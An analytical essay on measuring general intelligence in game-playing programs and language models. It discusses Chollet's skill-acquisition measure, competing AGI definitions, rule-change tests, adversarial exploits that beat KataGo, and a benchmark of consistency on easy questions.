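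In a 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached the broad level. The paper also introduced a set of puzzles that later led to the ARC-AGI-3 games. Language models that solve these games without instructions seem to have reached the broad level within small puzzle games, unless their developers trained them on very similar puzzles.

Nim shows that abundant training data does not guarantee a high level of skill. The five-heap game that Zhou and Riis used has only 3,840 positions, few enough for self-play to visit them all many times, but their trained network still got some of them badly wrong.

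### Measuring the cost of learning a variant

Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and accounts for what the system already knew, how much it practised, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent over that range.

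He also distinguishes a procedure that trains networks to play games from the networks it produces. The procedure is an "intelligent system" in his terms, and a finished network is only a "skill program", a fixed record of what the procedure had learned by then. On this view, AlphaZero's intelligence is a property of its training procedure, so no match against Stockfish could measure it.

Two programs that are equally good at ordinary chess could need different amounts of practice to learn chess without castling, even if both are given the new rule. If one needs 10,000 practice games to play the variant as well as a specialist and the other needs a million, they reach the same skill, but the first uses its practice 100 times as efficiently. Chollet would want the comparison repeated on many variants that the developers did not know about in advance.

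The published no-castling network can't be used to measure how much training an ordinary chess network would need to adapt, because it started from random weights and trained on about 4 billion positions, counting repeats. The young masters in Chennai played sensible games without castling after very little practice, but they had already played ordinary chess for years. A fair comparison would start from the ordinary chess network and chart its strength as it trained on the variant. Rigaux and Kashima drew such a curve for a network moving from 5×5 chess to the full board, but nobody has published one for chess without castling.

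Even then, it would be hard to decide which earlier practice to count. The network has trained on billions of positions from ordinary chess, and the masters have played it for thousands of hours. If that counts as prior knowledge rather than as practice for the variant, both start with a great deal of knowledge and have little left to learn. The decision is harder still for language models, because their training text probably includes articles about the variant.

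The size of the change matters as well. Adapting quickly to a ban on castling would be less impressive than adapting quickly to misère Hex, which reverses the goal of the game. Chollet also considers whether the developers foresaw the change. KataGo copes immediately when komi changes from 7.5 to 6.5, but David Wu planned for that, so it is little evidence of flexibility.

Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Even if the reply is right, Chollet's measure can still be useful here because it accounts for how much retraining a rule change requires, which a test of final skill does not.

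### Whether retraining counts against a system

Definitions of general intelligence differ on whether a program that needs retraining after a rule change qualifies. Chollet discusses two older definitions. One is a single sentence that Legg and Hutter distilled from about 70 definitions in 2007, and the other is Hernández-Orallo's later paraphrase of a view held by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research.

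Two newer definitions, both of artificial general intelligence (AGI), are meant for current AI systems. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates how well a system performs and, separately, how broad its abilities are. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing.

| Definition | What it measures | A game program that needs retraining |
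|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Does badly as a fixed network, and better if its training procedure counts as part of it |
| McCarthy, as paraphrased | Doing tasks that the machine has never seen and that nobody prepared it for | Fails if people have to arrange the retraining |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance, and breadth across mental tasks, including learning new skills | Superhuman but narrow, which is how they classify AlphaZero |
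| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities, compared with an educated adult | Scores very low, mainly because it lacks most of the ten |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Depends on how much retraining it needs |

None of these definitions makes AlphaZero's chess network generally intelligent. They differ more over the training procedure, where the main question is who does the retraining. Practising a new game also changes a person, and nobody takes that as evidence that the person lacks general intelligence. With KataGo, people noticed the trouble with rings, chose the positions to train on and started the training. A program that detected a rule change and began practising by itself might end up with the same weights as one that people had retrained, but it would have a much better claim to generality under McCarthy's definition.

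A language model that reads a new rule and keeps playing needs no retraining, which gives it an advantage under all five. But the model may lose what it learned about a game when the conversation ends. Hendrycks and colleagues count long-term memory storage as one of their ten abilities, so this forgetting would lower its score.

### From go programs to frontier models

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether AI systems in general eventually become reliable in the worst case as their average performance improves. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. After beating it, they concluded that "capabilities are not enough" to make a system robust.

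Tseng and colleagues give several reasons why go should have been a favourable place to look for robustness:

- Go programs are far better than people on average, which in 2024 was not generally true of language models.
- An attacker can only choose among the legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can type anything.
- Go is a contest with a single winner, so training for ordinary strength should also prepare a program for hostile opponents.
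- The researchers already knew about one attack, and people can easily explain to a beginner how to stop it.

If robustness did not come with skill even here, they argue, developers elsewhere can't assume that it will.

After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo lost most of its ordinary games to the version without that training. In principle a perfect player is both strong and impossible to exploit, but a network with limited training had to give up some ordinary strength to become harder to exploit.

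Tseng and colleagues wrote that language models, on average, struggled to surpass people. That premise is now dated, because the best models contribute to research on famous mathematical problems. These models are now more like KataGo, with very high skill and unknown weak points, so the change does not weaken the comparison.

The go results refute the general claim that superhuman skill always brings reliability, because one counterexample is enough. They can't show how common or serious such weaknesses are in other kinds of system, but there are other known cases. Chollet notes that within days of OpenAI Five's public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably, although it won more than 99% of its public games overall. Tseng and colleagues also cite direct evidence that hostile inputs cause severe failures in language models, which supports a warning about those models better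 than the go results do.

The main reason to doubt the comparison is that KataGo plays only go and learned it from games against itself, whereas a language model learns from text by millions of people, who do not all share the same blind spot. A user can also warn a language model about rings in words, as they would warn a beginner, which is impossible with KataGo. They can tell the model about a new rule too, and the strong results on newly invented card games show that leading models can use written rules well.

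A model that can read a warning may still not act on it. The Gemini models followed a rule that the trading game farmers did not have, and some of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested wrote down sound advice about Othello and then ignored it. Broad training probably removes some weaknesses of the kind KataGo has, but a broadly trained model may still use what it knows inconsistently.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

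*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured that consistency on questions most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants.

Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure, which gives credit for a family of variants if the model succeeds in any of several tries. On a strict measure, which requires consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. One weaker model scored 18.6% on the strict measure, despite a lenient score of at least 98.5%.

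Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict measure shows how a small error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right, but it doesn't prove that the best models are deeply confused about easy questions.

The questions also aren't representative of easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it in four attempts, so the test concentrates on known weak spots. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model could do badly on the neon sign question and still follow a new chess rule perfectly.

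KataGo learned to defend against one kind of ring and then lost to another that a person would have handled in the same way. A model that answers one exam question but fails a close variant from the same family has a milder form of this problem, and here no adversary spent months searching for the variant. The best models' failures are also far rarer than KataGo's losses to its adversaries. The exam adds to the go studies by providing evidence that average scores can hide unreliability in broadly trained systems too, under fairly ordinary conditions.

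### Are rule changes a fair test?

There is a good case that rule changes are a poor measure of generality. Bilalić and colleagues' objection to the bridge experiment applies here too, since an altered game is arguably a new game. People, the usual standard of general intelligence, can also do badly when a goal is reversed, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Chollet describes a puzzle in which people look for the shortest route through a set of points. They are very good at it when there are few points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

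The choice of rule is also a problem, because there is no agreed scale for the size of a rule change. A tester could make a program look brittle by choosing misère Hex, or flexible by choosing a different komi.

Such tests can also give misleading rankings of generality. Fairy-Stockfish can play a new chess variant immediately, while GPT-5.4 struggled even with ordinary Connect Four. By that standard, the chess program looks more general, although it can only play games of this type.

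These objections are sound when a single rule-change score is treated as a measure of general intelligence. They are weaker when the score is used to test a specific claim. For example, banning castling is a reasonable way to test the claim that a network understands chess, and not just the positions common in its training. A large loss of strength would count against the claim, while a good result would support it only for similar rule changes.

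Chollet's accounting also applies to Fairy-Stockfish, because most of the engine's flexibility comes from its developers. He likewise regards new levels from a known level generator as a test of local generalization only, because developers can train agents on as many levels as they like. A rule change that nobody on the development team has seen is harder to prepare for.

A tester can answer the complaint about how rule changes are chosen by drawing many at random from a list fixed in advance, keeping them secret from developers, and giving the same changes to human experts. Reporting each player's strength before the change, just after it, and after set amounts of practice would distinguish a temporary drop from an inability to learn. People would then also be marked down on longest-route puzzles, in proportion to how long they took to improve.
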